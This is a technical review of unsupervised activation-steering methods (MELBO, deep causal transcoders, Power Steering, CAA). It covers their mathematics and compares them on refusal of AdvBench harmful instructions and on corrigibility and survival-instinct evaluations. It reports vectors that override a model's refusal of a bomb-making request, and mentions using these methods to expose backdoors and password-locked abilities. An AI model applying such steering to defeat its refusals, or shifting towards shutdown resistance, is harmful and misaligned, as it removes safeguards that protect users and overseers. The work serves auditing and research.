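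The lengths of 0.75 for Llama-3.2-1B and 20 for the "write code" vectors suggest that a fixed length is just as unreliable across models. But a length set relative to the stream's does not account for where a model's gates open. If a few channels have very large values, they also inflate the stream's length, and the resulting push may be too long for all the other channels.

Shortening a vector after training can remove its effect entirely. The "write code" vectors stopped working when scaled down from length 20 to 7, as one would expect if a vector had to exceed a threshold length to have an effect. Averaging them also reduced the length, because the average of n orthogonal vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √n. The average of eight such vectors of length 20 has a length of about 7. If the average fails, its length alone could be the reason, so testing whether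 the vectors share an effect would require rescaling the average to 20 first.

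## Second-order and higher-order expansions: deep causal transcoding

MELBO measures how far a push moves the target layer, but not the direction of the movement. In his next project, Mack modelled both by fitting a network with one hidden layer to the downstream change Δ, and used its input weights as steering vectors. He calls this kind of network a deep causal transcoder (DCT). It is "deep" because about ten or more layers separate the source from the target, and "causal" because it learns from the effects of pushes, not from activations on ordinary text.

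### Circuits with a single step

Mack's main example is refusal. Suppose an early layer writes a direction that means "the user is asking for harmful information". A later layer reads that direction, passes the result through a nonlinear gate, and writes a direction that makes the model refuse. Mack's hypothesis is that many high-level behaviours depend on simple circuits like this one, and that the change across a deep stack of layers is roughly the sum of their outputs. For a unit vector θ and a push of length R,

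Δ(Rθ) = Σ f_ℓ(⟨v_ℓ, θ⟩) u_ℓ + ε(θ).

Circuit ℓ reads the direction v_ℓ, applies its own gate f_ℓ and writes the direction u_ℓ. Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product, and ε is the part of the change that does not have this form.

The circuits can be at different depths. Each one contributes to Δ if it lies between the source and target layers, so a wide gap includes more of them. A wide gap should also filter out unimportant intermediate results, whose effects tend to fade over the following layers. But a very wide gap takes more compute and leaves more layers that can erase or reuse a direction. It also includes more multi-step computation, which adds to ε.

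Mack suggests that backdoors and concealed abilities could work the same way. In a backdoored model, a circuit might detect the trigger and produce the planted behaviour. In a password-locked model, a circuit might detect that the password is missing and write a direction that suppresses the ability.

This hypothesis goes further than the high-impact principle behind MELBO, which required only the input directions to be meaningful. If a DCT recovers real circuits, its output directions should be meaningful too, and removing them from the target layer should change the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

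### The network and its loss

The DCT has the same form as the hypothesis, but with one activation function σ for all m hidden units:

Δ̂(θ) = Σ α_ℓ σ(⟨v_ℓ, θ⟩) u_ℓ.

All the u_ℓ and v_ℓ have length 1, and α_ℓ ≥ 0 is the strength of the unit. Mack calls each unit a factor. He tried the activation functions x, x² and eˣ − 1, which give the linear, quadratic and exponential versions of the method.

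Mack trains the network to match the derivatives of Δ at zero, which one can compute in any chosen direction. Training it on random pushes and the changes they cause would take a huge number of samples, because a random push is nearly at right angles to any given v_ℓ, so most samples would barely affect the gates.

Let T⁽ᵏ⁾ be the array of all k-th derivatives of Δ at θ = 0. T⁽¹⁾ is the Jacobian J. T⁽²⁾ has three indices and holds one matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, for each coordinate of the target layer. Arrays with more than two indices are called tensors. If T̂⁽ᵏ⁾ is the corresponding tensor for the DCT, the loss is

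L = Σₖ (1/k!) ‖RᵏT⁽ᵏ⁾ − T̂⁽ᵏ⁾‖²,

where k runs over all orders from 1 upwards and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

The powers of R determine which orders matter. If the derivative tensors of Δ were all the same size, the second order would have 0.005 times the weight of the first at R = 0.1, and the fit would depend almost entirely on J. At R = 3, the second order would have 4.5 times the weight of the first, and the eighth and ninth orders would have the most weight, about 119 times that of the first. Mack expects the very high orders to be noisy, so R should be large enough for the nonlinear part to matter but no larger than necessary. His calibration procedure from the previous section is meant to find such a value.

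The activation function determines which derivatives the DCT can match. A linear DCT has only first derivatives, and a quadratic one has only second derivatives. In both cases, the other orders add a constant to the loss, and changing R only rescales the strengths. An exponential DCT has derivatives of every order, because all derivatives of eˣ − 1 at zero equal 1, and R affects which directions fit best.

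### Two circuits that the Jacobian cannot separate

A small example shows why J may not be enough. Take two circuits, and leave out the push itself, which the residual stream carries along. One circuit reads a = (1, 0) and writes to the first target coordinate, e₁. The other reads b = (0.6, 0.8) and writes to the second, e₂. The two input directions are 53 degrees apart. If both gates are eˣ − 1, then

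Δ(θ) = (exp(a·θ) − 1)e₁ + (exp(b·θ) − 1)e₂.

Each gate has a slope of 1 at zero, so the rows of J are a and b:

J = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]].

JᵀJ is [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]], with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The right singular vectors are therefore (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), which are a + b and a − b rescaled to length 1. The top vector lies halfway between the true directions a and b, 27 degrees from each. The other is 63 degrees from a and 117 degrees from b, and reversing its sign swaps the two angles.

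Both e₁aᵀ + e₂bᵀ and the singular value decomposition σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ are correct ways to write J. A different network, whose circuits respond to v₁ and v₂ instead of a and b, could have the same Jacobian, so no method that uses J alone can distinguish the two networks.

### What second derivatives add

The second derivatives do distinguish them. The gates also have a second derivative of 1 at zero, so the Hessians of the two target coordinates are

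H₁ = aaᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and H₂ = bbᵀ = [[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]].

These matrices are slices of the tensor T⁽²⁾. Each slice here reveals one direction immediately, but only because each circuit writes to a coordinate of its own. In a real model many circuits write to every coordinate, so each slice is a mixture. To imitate this, take two mixed slices,

A = H₁ + H₂ and B = H₁ + 2H₂.

A single mixed slice is no better than the Jacobian. A happens to equal JᵀJ, so its eigenvectors are the singular vectors again. But multiplying B by the inverse of A gives

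BA⁻¹ = [[1, 0.75], [0, 2]],

and the eigenvectors of this matrix are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the two true directions.

To see why, let V be the matrix with columns a and b, and D the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2. Then A = VVᵀ and B = VDVᵀ. In the product BA⁻¹, Vᵀ cancels with its inverse, leaving BA⁻¹ = VDV⁻¹. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of V, a and b, which need not be orthogonal.

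This method dates from the 1970s and is called Jennrich's algorithm. *Guaranteed Tensor Decomposition via Orthogonalized Alternating Least Squares* (Sharan and Valiant, 2017) explains that it recovers the factors exactly if the tensor has no noise and the factors are linearly independent, but that it is extremely sensitive to errors. In the example, an error of 0.05 in the zero entry of BA⁻¹ rotates the first eigenvector by about 3 degrees. If B had been H₁ + 1.1H₂, the eigenvalues would have been 1 and 1.1, and the same error would have rotated the eigenvector by 21 degrees. With hundreds of circuits, many eigenvalues would be about that close.

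Even exact second derivatives can't separate the circuits if both write to the same target direction, because every slice is then a multiple of aaᵀ + bbᵀ. Third derivatives still can, which is one reason to use higher orders. Mack suspects that this case is common in language models, with many source directions leading to fewer target directions. The 800 orthogonal "write code" vectors from the previous section are consistent with this.

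### The linear version

A linear DCT fits J as a sum of terms α_ℓu_ℓv_ℓᵀ. Many different sums fit equally well, so Mack requires the u_ℓ to be orthogonal to one another and the v_ℓ likewise, which makes the fit the singular value decomposition. The algorithm has a single step and needs only first derivatives. It takes as much compute as calculating the Jacobian, either exactly or with the random-projection shortcut.

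The linear version recovers the true circuits if their input directions are mutually orthogonal, their output directions are mutually orthogonal, and no two circuits have the same strength. It can't find more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, which is a serious restriction if models represent more features than that.

Wedin's theorem also limits how much a small error from ε can change the singular vectors, but the limit is useful only where the singular values are well separated. In *Power Steering*, the singular values were nearly equal beyond roughly the top five, so even if the circuits were perfectly orthogonal, the theorem would give a useful limit for only the first few individual directions.

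### The quadratic version

A quadratic DCT fits the second-derivative tensor by minimising

‖T⁽²⁾ − Σ α_ℓ u_ℓ ⊗ v_ℓ ⊗ v_ℓ‖².

The symbol ⊗ stands for the product that turns three vectors into a tensor whose entries are products of one coordinate from each vector. Writing a tensor as a sum of such products is called a CP decomposition. Unlike a matrix decomposition, it is often unique even when the vectors aren't required to be orthogonal. However, finding the best fit is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm is fast on every tensor.

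The standard practical method is alternating least squares (ALS), which holds all but one set of vectors fixed, solves for the remaining set as an ordinary least-squares problem, and then moves on to the next set. Sharan and Valiant show that ALS can get stuck when a few factors are much stronger than the rest, because several estimates then converge on the same strong factor. Mack had a similar problem in his first experiments, where plain ALS often collapsed to a few uninteresting directions.

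Sharan and Valiant's remedy is to make the estimates orthogonal at the start of each round, so that they have to begin in different places. Mack's version of their algorithm starts from the random-projection estimate of the singular vectors and repeats four steps:

1. Replace the current v_ℓ with orthogonal unit vectors that span the same space.
2. Set each u_ℓ to T⁽²⁾(·, v_ℓ, v_ℓ), the second derivative of Δ along v_ℓ.
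3. Set each v_ℓ to T⁽²⁾(u_ℓ, v_ℓ, ·), which is the Hessian of u_ℓ·Δ multiplied by v_ℓ.
4. Rescale all the vectors to length 1.

Finally, solving a system of linear equations gives the strengths α_ℓ. The final v_ℓ need not be orthogonal, because the third step changes them after the first step orthogonalizes them. Mack also tried orthogonalizing the u_ℓ, but this was less stable and gave less interesting results. He takes this as another sign that many source directions lead to the same few target directions.

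The full tensor would have about 69 billion entries for a 4,096-dimensional stream, but the algorithm never builds it. The second step takes two nested forward-mode derivatives per factor, and the third takes one forward-mode derivative followed by a backward pass. Ten rounds with 512 factors would need 5,120 calculations of each kind, and each takes more compute than an ordinary gradient.

Sharan and Valiant prove that a form of their algorithm recovers all k factors if the factors overlap very little. The largest cosine similarity between any two factors, multiplied by the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest, must be well below 1/k². For random factors in d dimensions, the proof works when k is small compared with the fourth root of d. When d is 4,096, the fourth root is 8, but Mack typically fits 512 factors. With that many, 1/k² is about 0.000004, while random directions in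 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so even random factors would not meet the condition.

Mack's version also differs from the theorem in other ways. The proof covers tensors that are symmetric in all three indices, whereas a DCT has different input and output directions. The algorithm analysed in the proof starts from random vectors and periodically randomises the estimates that have not yet converged, while Mack starts from estimates based on the Jacobian. He also uses the same estimate for both input slots of the tensor to save compute, and acknowledges that this has no theoretical guarantee.

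Sharan and Valiant believe that their limit comes more from their analysis than from the algorithm. In tests with 30 random factors in 100 dimensions, the algorithm recovered every factor from tensors without noise, even when the factors' strengths were very uneven, but it missed some of the weakest when there was noise. It took less than five seconds on a tensor of this size, while a more elaborate method took about 30 minutes. Slower algorithms have much stronger guarantees and can recover up to about d¹·⁵ random factors, but Mack rules them out for language models because they require too much computation.

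The two-circuit example shows a more basic problem, which is that Mack's algorithm never leaves the singular vectors if it starts from them. Other starting points do not help, because the first estimate converges to the halfway direction (0.89, 0.45) from almost anywhere, and the first step then forces the other estimate to begin at (0.45, −0.89), where it stays. The second derivatives contain enough information to find both circuits, as BA⁻¹ shows, but this algorithm does not extract it.

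The cause is the overlap between a and b, whose cosine similarity is 0.6. For two equally strong circuits with orthogonal outputs, the first estimate ends up halfway between the input directions whenever their cosine similarity exceeds 0.5. Below that, it moves towards one of them, and at a similarity of 0.3 it ends about 2 degrees from it. For highly correlated factors, Sharan and Valiant recommend using orthogonal estimates for the first few rounds and then switching to ordinary ALS.

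Using higher-order information also doesn't guarantee better results on language data. Sharan and Valiant built word embeddings, vectors that represent word meanings, from counts of how often three words occurred close together in Wikipedia. With a five-word window, their method solved 46 per cent of a mixed set of word analogies. A singular value decomposition of word-pair counts solved 54 per cent. They were unsure whether their method scored lower because of sparse data, the way they scaled the counts, or something more fundamental.

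### Causal importance and similarity

Mack derived the exponential version by rewriting the loss. Expanding the square at each order k gives three parts: a constant, a term that measures how well the factors match the model's derivatives, and a term that compares the factors with one another. For the exponential version, the second of these involves the sum over k of

(Rᵏ/k!) T⁽ᵏ⁾(u_ℓ, v_ℓ, …, v_ℓ).

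This is the Taylor series of ⟨u_ℓ, Δ(Rv_ℓ)⟩. If the series converges to the true value, one can replace infinitely many derivatives with a single run of the model. Minimising L is then equivalent to maximising

Σ α_ℓ ⟨u_ℓ, Δ(Rv_ℓ)⟩ − ½ Σ α_ℓ α_ℓ′ ⟨u_ℓ, u_ℓ′⟩ (exp⟨v_ℓ, v_ℓ′⟩ − 1),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of factors, including each factor with itself. Mack calls the first sum the causal importance of the factors and the second a similarity penalty. His own statement of the formula leaves out the α_ℓ in the first sum and the pairs with ℓ = ℓ′ in the second. The expansion produces both, and without the self-pairs nothing would stop a lone factor's strength from growing forever.

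The penalty allows input directions to overlap. If two factors have orthogonal output directions, the penalty on the pair is zero however close their input directions are. If they have equal strength, the same output direction and a cosine similarity of 0.6 between their input directions, the penalty as a fraction of that on two identical factors is 0.6 in the linear version, 0.36 in the quadratic version and 0.48 in the exponential version.

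With one factor, the objective reduces to a MELBO search. The best u for a given v points along Δ(Rv), and the best α is ‖Δ(Rv)‖/(e − 1). Substituting these leaves

‖Δ(Rv)‖² / (2(e − 1)),

so the best v is the one with the largest downstream change. This is the MELBO objective with p = 2 and q = 1, except that Mack now averages the changes over positions and prompts before measuring their length. A DCT extends the search to many directions at once and replaces the strict requirement of orthogonality with a penalty.

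The difference matters in the two-circuit example. For R up to about 2, the push with the largest effect is still the halfway direction. At R = 3, two pushes tie for the largest effect, one about 6 degrees from a and the other about 6 degrees from b. A MELBO search would find one of them, say the one near b. But its next vector would have to be orthogonal to the first, so it would end up about 43 degrees from a.

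### Orthogonalised gradient iteration

To train exponential DCTs, Mack adapted the four steps of the quadratic algorithm. He calls the result orthogonalised gradient iteration, or OGI. It also starts from the random-projection estimate, and then repeats these steps:

1. Replace the current v_ℓ with orthogonal unit vectors that span the same space.
2. Run the model with each Rv_ℓ added at the source layer, and record Δ(Rv_ℓ).
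3. Run a backward pass from the number ⟨u_ℓ, Δ(Rv_ℓ)⟩ to get its gradient with respect to v_ℓ.
4. Replace u_ℓ with Δ(Rv_ℓ) and v_ℓ with the gradient, and rescale both to length 1.

The fourth step replaces the old vector with the gradient, rescaled to the fixed length, which amounts to gradient ascent with an infinitely large step. At a maximum on the sphere, the gradient points along the vector itself, so the replacement leaves the vector unchanged. This does not guarantee that the iteration reaches a maximum. For very small R, Δ(Rv) is close to RJv and the gradient is close to RJᵀu, so OGI becomes a form of the block power iteration that Ayyub used.

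The updates ignore the similarity penalty. Only the first step keeps the factors apart, and the final directions can still overlap, as in the quadratic algorithm. The penalty matters again at the end, when a linear system determines the strengths. Solving this system makes the DCT predict the correct response along u_ℓ to a push along v_ℓ, for every factor. The definition of a DCT requires the strengths to be positive, but this calculation does not guarantee it.

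In the two-circuit example with R = 3, OGI can start from the input directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), with output directions from J. The first estimate then settles about 6 degrees from b. The second must begin each round at right angles to the first, more than 40 degrees from a, but the gradient step brings it within a degree of a. OGI nearly recovers two directions that neither the Jacobian nor the quadratic algorithm could separate. However, the example suits OGI because the gates are themselves exponential. With linear gates, no value of R would separate the circuits. The result also depends on the starting directions, because starting exactly from the singular vectors would leave the first estimate halfway between a and b.

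OGI can also determine the sign of a steering vector, which the singular value decomposition and the quadratic version leave undetermined. Changing the sign of v alone does not affect the quadratic fit, but it changes an exponential factor from exp(⟨v, θ⟩) to exp(−⟨v, θ⟩), which is a different function.

OGI needs only first derivatives, though it computes them at Rv_ℓ instead of at zero. With 512 factors, it typically converged in about ten iterations, or 5,120 backward passes, which is 25 per cent more than the 4,096 needed for an exact Jacobian of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. This slightly understates the extra compute, because OGI also needs a new forward pass for each factor in each iteration, while all the rows of a Jacobian can share one. On a 7-billion-parameter model with a single prompt, training 512 vectors took about 30 seconds on one H100 GPU. Mack reports that MELBO needed 100 to 1,000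 optimiser steps, compared with about ten iterations for OGI. Convergence was smoother with 512 factors than with 8 or 64.

Mack recommends OGI as the default method, partly for its results and partly for its low compute requirements. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) also uses the exponential version of deep causal transcoding, as an unsupervised baseline. But this is the only one of the three versions without a theorem about recovering the true directions. Mack considers recovery plausible when the directions overlap little, and cites a preliminary test on synthetic data in which the algorithm found them.

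### Whether the Taylor series holds at the chosen R

The equivalence between the loss and the restated objective depends on the Taylor series. Mack assumes that R is no larger than the series' radius of convergence, the distance within which its terms have a finite sum. One can calculate this radius for some parts of a single layer. The smooth activation function in a SwiGLU block is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and its series converges for any change in x smaller than π. The series for the normalisation step converges if the push is shorter than the stream it joins (ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero). A push of 0.35 times the stream's length meets this condition, but ten layers in a row could have a much smaller radius than any one part.

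Convergence is also not sufficient. The closed ReLU neuron from the previous section contributes nothing to any derivative at zero, so its Taylor series converges at every R, but to a function in which the neuron never opens. Matching derivatives at zero, even infinitely many of them, would miss this neuron. OGI runs the model with the full push, so it could still find the neuron at R = 2 if one of its starting directions opens it.

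OGI can therefore still find useful vectors when the Taylor series fails. But we can then no longer argue that the vectors fit the model's derivatives, which is part of the reason to expect them to match real circuits.

### How much the one-step circuits leave out

Part of the remainder ε comes from the push itself rather than from deep computation, because Δ includes the push, which contributes an identity matrix to J. In 4,096 dimensions, 512 factors can account for at most an eighth of that matrix's squared Frobenius norm, and the rest stays in the remainder however simple the layers are. The push also adds R⟨u_ℓ, v_ℓ⟩ to the causal importance of each factor, which slightly favours factors whose output resembles their input. This term is at most R, so it should matter little for a push with a large downstream effect.

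Gates that combine two inputs are a bigger problem. Suppose a later layer writes u in proportion to the product of two readings, x = ⟨a, θ⟩ and y = ⟨b, θ⟩, where a and b are orthogonal here. No single factor can represent this, but two quadratic factors can, since

xy = ½((x + y)/√2)² − ½((x − y)/√2)².

The DCT would then return the directions a + b and a − b, although the layer reads a and b. The Jacobian led to the same error in the two-circuit example, but here the cause is the assumption of one-step circuits, and a perfect fit would not reveal it. Such products are common. Each hidden unit of a SwiGLU block multiplies two readings of the stream, and the Qwen and Mistral models that Mack tested all use these blocks. Attention also multiplies what it reads from a token by a weight that depends on the stream.

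Mack hopes that ε is small, especially after averaging over prompts and positions. But he judges his DCTs by their vectors' effects on the model, not by how much of Δ they reproduce. One could measure the latter directly by comparing Δ̂ with Δ on pushes not used in training, including combinations of two input directions. If one-step circuits explain most of the change, the response to a combination should be close to the sum of the individual factors' predictions. Large errors only on combinations would point to products like xy.

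Even a good fit would not show which direction the model uses for a concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the Jacobian from activations to logits has a large null space, a set of directions with no first-order effect on the output. Adding any of them to a steering vector leaves the output nearly unchanged, so infinitely many vectors produce the same behaviour. A DCT avoids part of this ambiguity by fixing the steering vector's length. If half of the vector's squared length lay in directions without effect, the useful part would have only 71 per cent of the allowed length, so the search would select a vector with no such component. But the direction that produces the largest effect for its length need not be the one that ordinary text activates.

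## Whether the nonlinear methods find better directions than the Jacobian

Researchers have compared linear and nonlinear methods in two sets of experiments, and the results seem to conflict. In 2024, Mack found that exponential DCTs gave stronger steering vectors than the singular vectors of the Jacobian. In 2026, Ayyub and Strand found that singular vectors did almost as well as MELBO, although MELBO searches at the full steering length.

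### Mack's comparison on refusal

Mack used Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and AdvBench, a set of 521 harmful instructions that a chat model should refuse. He shuffled the instructions ten times. For each shuffle, he trained on the first 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 16 instructions and tested on the last 100. The source layer was 10 and the target layer was 20.

He compared four versions of the DCT: linear with the exact Jacobian, linear with the random-projection shortcut, quadratic, and exponential. Each supplied 512 steering vectors. The exponential version learned all 512 separately. The other three don't determine the sign of a direction, so he took 256 directions from each and added their negatives.

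A vector's score was the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "Sorry", averaged over instructions. Mack picked the vector with the highest score on the first 32 instructions of each shuffle and measured its score on the 100 test instructions. The exponential version scored highest at every training size, followed by the quadratic version, the random projection and the exact Jacobian. The exponential version's scores stopped improving at 12 training instructions and fell at 16, though the error bars were wide. Mack suggests using 12 training instructions by default, or even 8.

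He attributes the ranking to the requirement that singular vectors be orthogonal, and cites as support that the random projection outperformed the exact Jacobian. This support is weak because the random projection's steering vectors are orthogonal too. Only its target-layer directions can overlap, and this experiment did not steer with those. The random projection also had fewer useful candidates, with at most 32 informative directions, so it is unclear why it outperformed the exact Jacobian.

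The random projection is the fairer baseline for the quadratic and exponential algorithms because they start from it. Mack agrees that it is not much worse than the exponential version at finding a single good vector, and he suggests trying it first when looking for one prominent behaviour. For listing many behaviours, he prefers the exponential version, partly because of the limit of 32 directions. He also had the impression that the random projection missed many interesting vectors, though he did not quantify this.

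The choice of R may also have favoured the exponential version. Mack used his calibrated length for all four, but only the exponential version trains at that length, where the Jacobian already approximates the full response poorly.

The ranking also depends on one behaviour, one model and one pair of words. Mack calls the logit difference an imperfect proxy for compliance, and he did not score the steered text for fluency, although he noticed no loss of it. His ten shuffles measure how much the result varies with the choice of instructions, but not with the model. He reports that the results generalise to other models, but the tests he describes on those models used only the exponential version.

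### Power Steering against MELBO and CAA

Ayyub ran his first comparison on Qwen3-14B and described it in *Power Steering*, which he posted in March 2026. He used two sets of multiple-choice questions from Anthropic, one about corrigibility and one about "survival instinct", meaning resistance to shutdown and a drive for self-preservation. He computed the vectors as follows:

| Method | Prompts used | Layers | Vectors computed | Vector chosen |
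|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Power Steering | 1 | 7 to 32 | 12 | number 9 |
| Power Steering, several prompts | 32 | 7 to 32 | 12 | number 3 |
| MELBO | 1 | 7 to 32 | 12 | number 5 |
| CAA | 150 | 22 | 1 | – |

Ayyub chose a vector by measuring how it changed the logit difference between the "survival" answer and the corrigible answer. He looked for a large shift that grew roughly in proportion to the vector's length. He then had the model answer 60 questions from each set at vector lengths from −25 to 25, where a negative length means the reversed vector.

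With every method, the share of corrigible answers changed roughly linearly with length. Power Steering and MELBO had similar effects, and both steered more strongly than CAA. All the methods worked better on the corrigibility questions than on the survival questions. None was reliable, since each shifted the median logit difference but left many individual questions on the wrong side.

With CAA, the model always chose A or B, whereas strong steering with the other methods produced many answers that were neither, usually in only one steering direction. The Power Steering vector from 32 prompts made the model incoherent when reversed, but in the positive direction it had a fairly large effect and the answers stayed clear.

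Ayyub also reports that the MELBO and Power Steering vectors overlapped much more than random directions would. Even slightly similar vectors would pass this test, because two random directions in a stream of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.1 would have about seven times that overlap and still be nearly at right angles.

The later workshop paper by Ayyub and Strand extends the benchmark to seven of Anthropic's evaluations of risks from advanced AI, again on Qwen3-14B. They measured the logit difference at the first token and also had a language model judge sampled answers. Power Steering's results were close to MELBO's on logits, but MELBO did modestly better on sampled text. Both methods steered more strongly than CAA, on the evaluation a vector came from and on the others.

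*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) also concludes that one can expect contrastive vectors to work only on the kind of data used to build them. But part of CAA's apparent weakness on Qwen3-14B could come from the choice of layer. If activations grow with depth as they do in Qwen3-8B, adding a vector of length 25 disturbs layer 7 much more than layer 22. That alone could make the early-layer methods steer more strongly and also spoil more answers. A fairer test would compare the methods at vector lengths that produce the same share of unclear answers.

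How CAA builds its vectors may also help keep answers clear. Both prompts in a pair end with an answer, so their difference should contain little that would stop the model from answering. MELBO and Power Steering look for any large change at the target layer, which can include a failure to answer.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The two comparisons used different nonlinear methods. MELBO's vectors were orthogonal, like Power Steering's, so Ayyub's test mostly measures the benefit of searching at full length. Mack's exponential DCT searches at full length and also lets its directions overlap. Both results can be correct if most of the benefit comes from overlap. The two-circuit example from the previous section shows how overlap could help, since orthogonality kept MELBO from finding the second circuit.

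Orthogonality may matter more as the number of vectors grows. Requiring 12 vectors to be orthogonal excludes little in a space of 5,120 dimensions. With hundreds of vectors, later ones are more likely to have lost the component they share with earlier ones. If the vectors can overlap, a large set can also include many variations on one successful direction.

Ayyub's way of choosing vectors probably narrowed the gap further. He preferred vectors whose effects grew linearly with length, which disfavoured those that do nothing until they pass a threshold. A finite-length search might find such threshold vectors, but the Jacobian would miss them. He also tried many lengths, so a vector that was weak at one length could have a stronger effect at another. Mack, by contrast, compared all his vectors at their calibrated length.

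The tasks also differ. If a model assigns substantial probability to both A and B, a small change in their logits can switch its answer. Overcoming refusal of a harmful request may take a larger perturbation, at which nonlinear effects can be larger. This is a conjecture, because neither study measured how nonlinear the response was on the other's task.

Mack's perturbations crossed 10 layers and Ayyub's crossed 25, but this difference does not explain the pattern by itself. The longer span contains more nonlinear gates, which should have favoured MELBO over Power Steering, yet the two methods performed nearly equally there. The models also come from different generations of Qwen, so training could account for some of the difference.

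No published study appears to have compared DCTs and Power Steering on the same model and prompts. Mack's exact linear version is the closest substitute, but it averages over token positions, unlike single-prompt Power Steering. A direct test would give each method the same layers, prompts, vector lengths and number of candidates. Adding an exponential DCT whose final vectors had to be orthogonal would separate the benefit of letting vectors overlap from the benefit of searching at full length.

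### Choosing the best of 12 or of 512

Only the search was unsupervised in these experiments. To choose a vector, Mack had to know that he wanted compliance and that "Sure" and "Sorry" would indicate whether the model complied. Ayyub had to know which answer to each question was corrigible.

The highest measured score among many vectors is inflated because it is partly due to chance. Suppose 512 vectors have the same true effect, and each one's measured effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2. An average over 32 prompts then has a standard error of about 0.35. The largest of 512 independent normal errors is typically about three standard errors above zero, so the best vector's measured effect would exceed its true effect by about 1.1. With 12 vectors and 60 prompts, the excess would be about 0.4.

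Mack removed this error from his final scores by testing on 100 separate instructions. Ayyub seems to have chosen his vectors using the same questions he later scored them on, so some of the error probably remains in his results. It should affect MELBO and Power Steering about equally, since each had 12 candidates. CAA had only one vector, at a layer chosen from earlier experiments, so the error favours the other two methods over CAA.

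A larger set of vectors will also usually contain a better one if their true effects differ, and testing on new prompts does not remove this advantage. If one method's vectors have true effects with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the best of 12 would typically have an effect of about 1.6. The best of 512 vectors from a worse method, with half that standard deviation, would typically reach about 1.5. Trying more vectors can thus make up for a poorer search. Putting 512 random vectors through Mack's selection would be a useful control, but he compared only the four versions of the DCT.

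If a behaviour depends on one particular direction, labels can select a good vector for it only if the search has found one close to that direction. Random sampling is unlikely to find one, because in 4,096 dimensions the best of 512 random vectors typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with any given direction. Labels also play a smaller part here than in CAA, where they determine the whole vector.

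For an auditor, however, choosing among the vectors is a large part of the work. An auditor who does not know which behaviour to expect cannot rank 512 vectors by a logit difference and would have to read samples of the output each one produces. Ayyub's best single-prompt Power Steering vector was number 9, so an auditor who read samples for only the top few would have missed it.

### When a linear method should be enough

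Two papers from 2026 help to explain when the Jacobian should be sufficient. The first is *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, by Skifstad, Yang and Chou. They bound the error of a linear prediction for one layer by ½L‖δ‖², where δ is the deviation from the point at which they computed the Jacobian, and L limits how fast the Jacobian can change. If a similar bound holds for the whole stack between source and target, then for a unit vector v,

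‖Δ(Rv) − RJv‖ ≤ ½LR².

Now compare the top singular vector v₁ with another unit vector w. Their linear effects differ in length by R(σ₁ − ‖Jw‖), and the two errors together are at most LR². The top vector therefore still has the larger effect at length R whenever

σ₁ − ‖Jw‖ > LR.

If σ₁ is 20 and L is 0.5, this condition holds for every R below 20 when ‖Jw‖ is 10, but only for R below 0.2 when ‖Jw‖ is 19.9. A linear method is therefore most trustworthy for short pushes along directions whose singular values are much larger than the rest. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the Jacobian can still give good vectors when the condition fails. Over many layers L may be very large, and in a ReLU model no such bound holds where a push switches a ReLU on or off.

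Skifstad and colleagues also tested how much a layer's Jacobian changes from one prompt to another. In Gemma-2-2B, they took 50 Jacobians per layer and scored the similarity of their leading left singular directions from 0 to 1. The similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers, even for unrelated prompts, but was around 0.5 in middle layers for prompts about the same concept.

This similarity allowed them to compute the Jacobians once and reuse them for steering. They used a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control-engineering method that balances the distance from a target against the size of the corrections needed to reach it. The targets came from labelled examples. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 3.26 to 0.12 per cent, and a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 53 to 76. A simpler controller with the same targets but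 no Jacobians reached 0.60 per cent and 61, so the linear model did more than provide feedback. In the truthfulness experiment, however, steering with the linear model lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 79 to 72 per cent.

Their controller measures the activations at every layer and adjusts the next correction, which limits how far errors can accumulate. Mack and Ayyub instead make a single early push and let it pass through 10 or 25 layers without correction, including middle layers of the kind where the Jacobians varied most. The controller's success is therefore good evidence that linear models work over short steps, but weaker evidence that one Jacobian works across many layers.

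The other paper covers longer spans. Nettasinghe and Joseph's reduced linear model of GPT-2-large stayed accurate for pushes with lengths from 0.01 to 0.5. Ayyub used much longer pushes, with lengths of up to 25, although lengths are not directly comparable between models.

Their test would also miss some nonlinear effects. They measured the response by pushing in both directions, subtracting one result from the other and dividing by twice the length of the push. If a push of length ε changes the score by gε + hε², this calculation gives exactly g, however large h is. Near-perfect agreement therefore doesn't rule out large second-order effects, which a quadratic DCT is meant to fit. Nettasinghe and Joseph describe their model as local and recommend checking any intervention in the full network.

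They also used the model to divide a push among several layers. In GPT-2-large, the resulting schedule needed the least energy (the sum of the squared push sizes) or tied for the least. Adding an equal push at every layer often took two to five times as much. The changes in the concept score were small, but dividing a push this way might extend the range of linear methods, because several small pushes may stay closer to the linear regime than one large push.

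If Δ(Rv), RJv and −Δ(−Rv) nearly agree, the response along v is close to linear at length R. A researcher can check this with two steered runs and one calculation of Jv per vector. The check applies only to directions already found, so it cannot rule out better ones that only a nonlinear search would reach.

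## What the directions do to a model's behaviour

Most of the vectors these methods find have no effect a reader would notice. Mack trained 32 orthogonal MELBO vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat with one prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions, and most of them only made the model reword its refusal. He describes four exceptions in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. One made the model treat the request as a question about Dungeons and Dragons, another as a question about Minecraft, and the remaining two made it treat the request as real and comply.

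### Refusals, games and style

The game vectors had similar effects on other prompts. When Mack asked how to tame a cat or mine for diamonds, the model steered with the Minecraft vector gave instructions for the game. When he asked about becoming invisible, the model steered with the Dungeons and Dragons vector listed spells and potions. Mack chose questions that made sense both in a game and in real life, so it is unclear how the vectors would affect questions unrelated to games.

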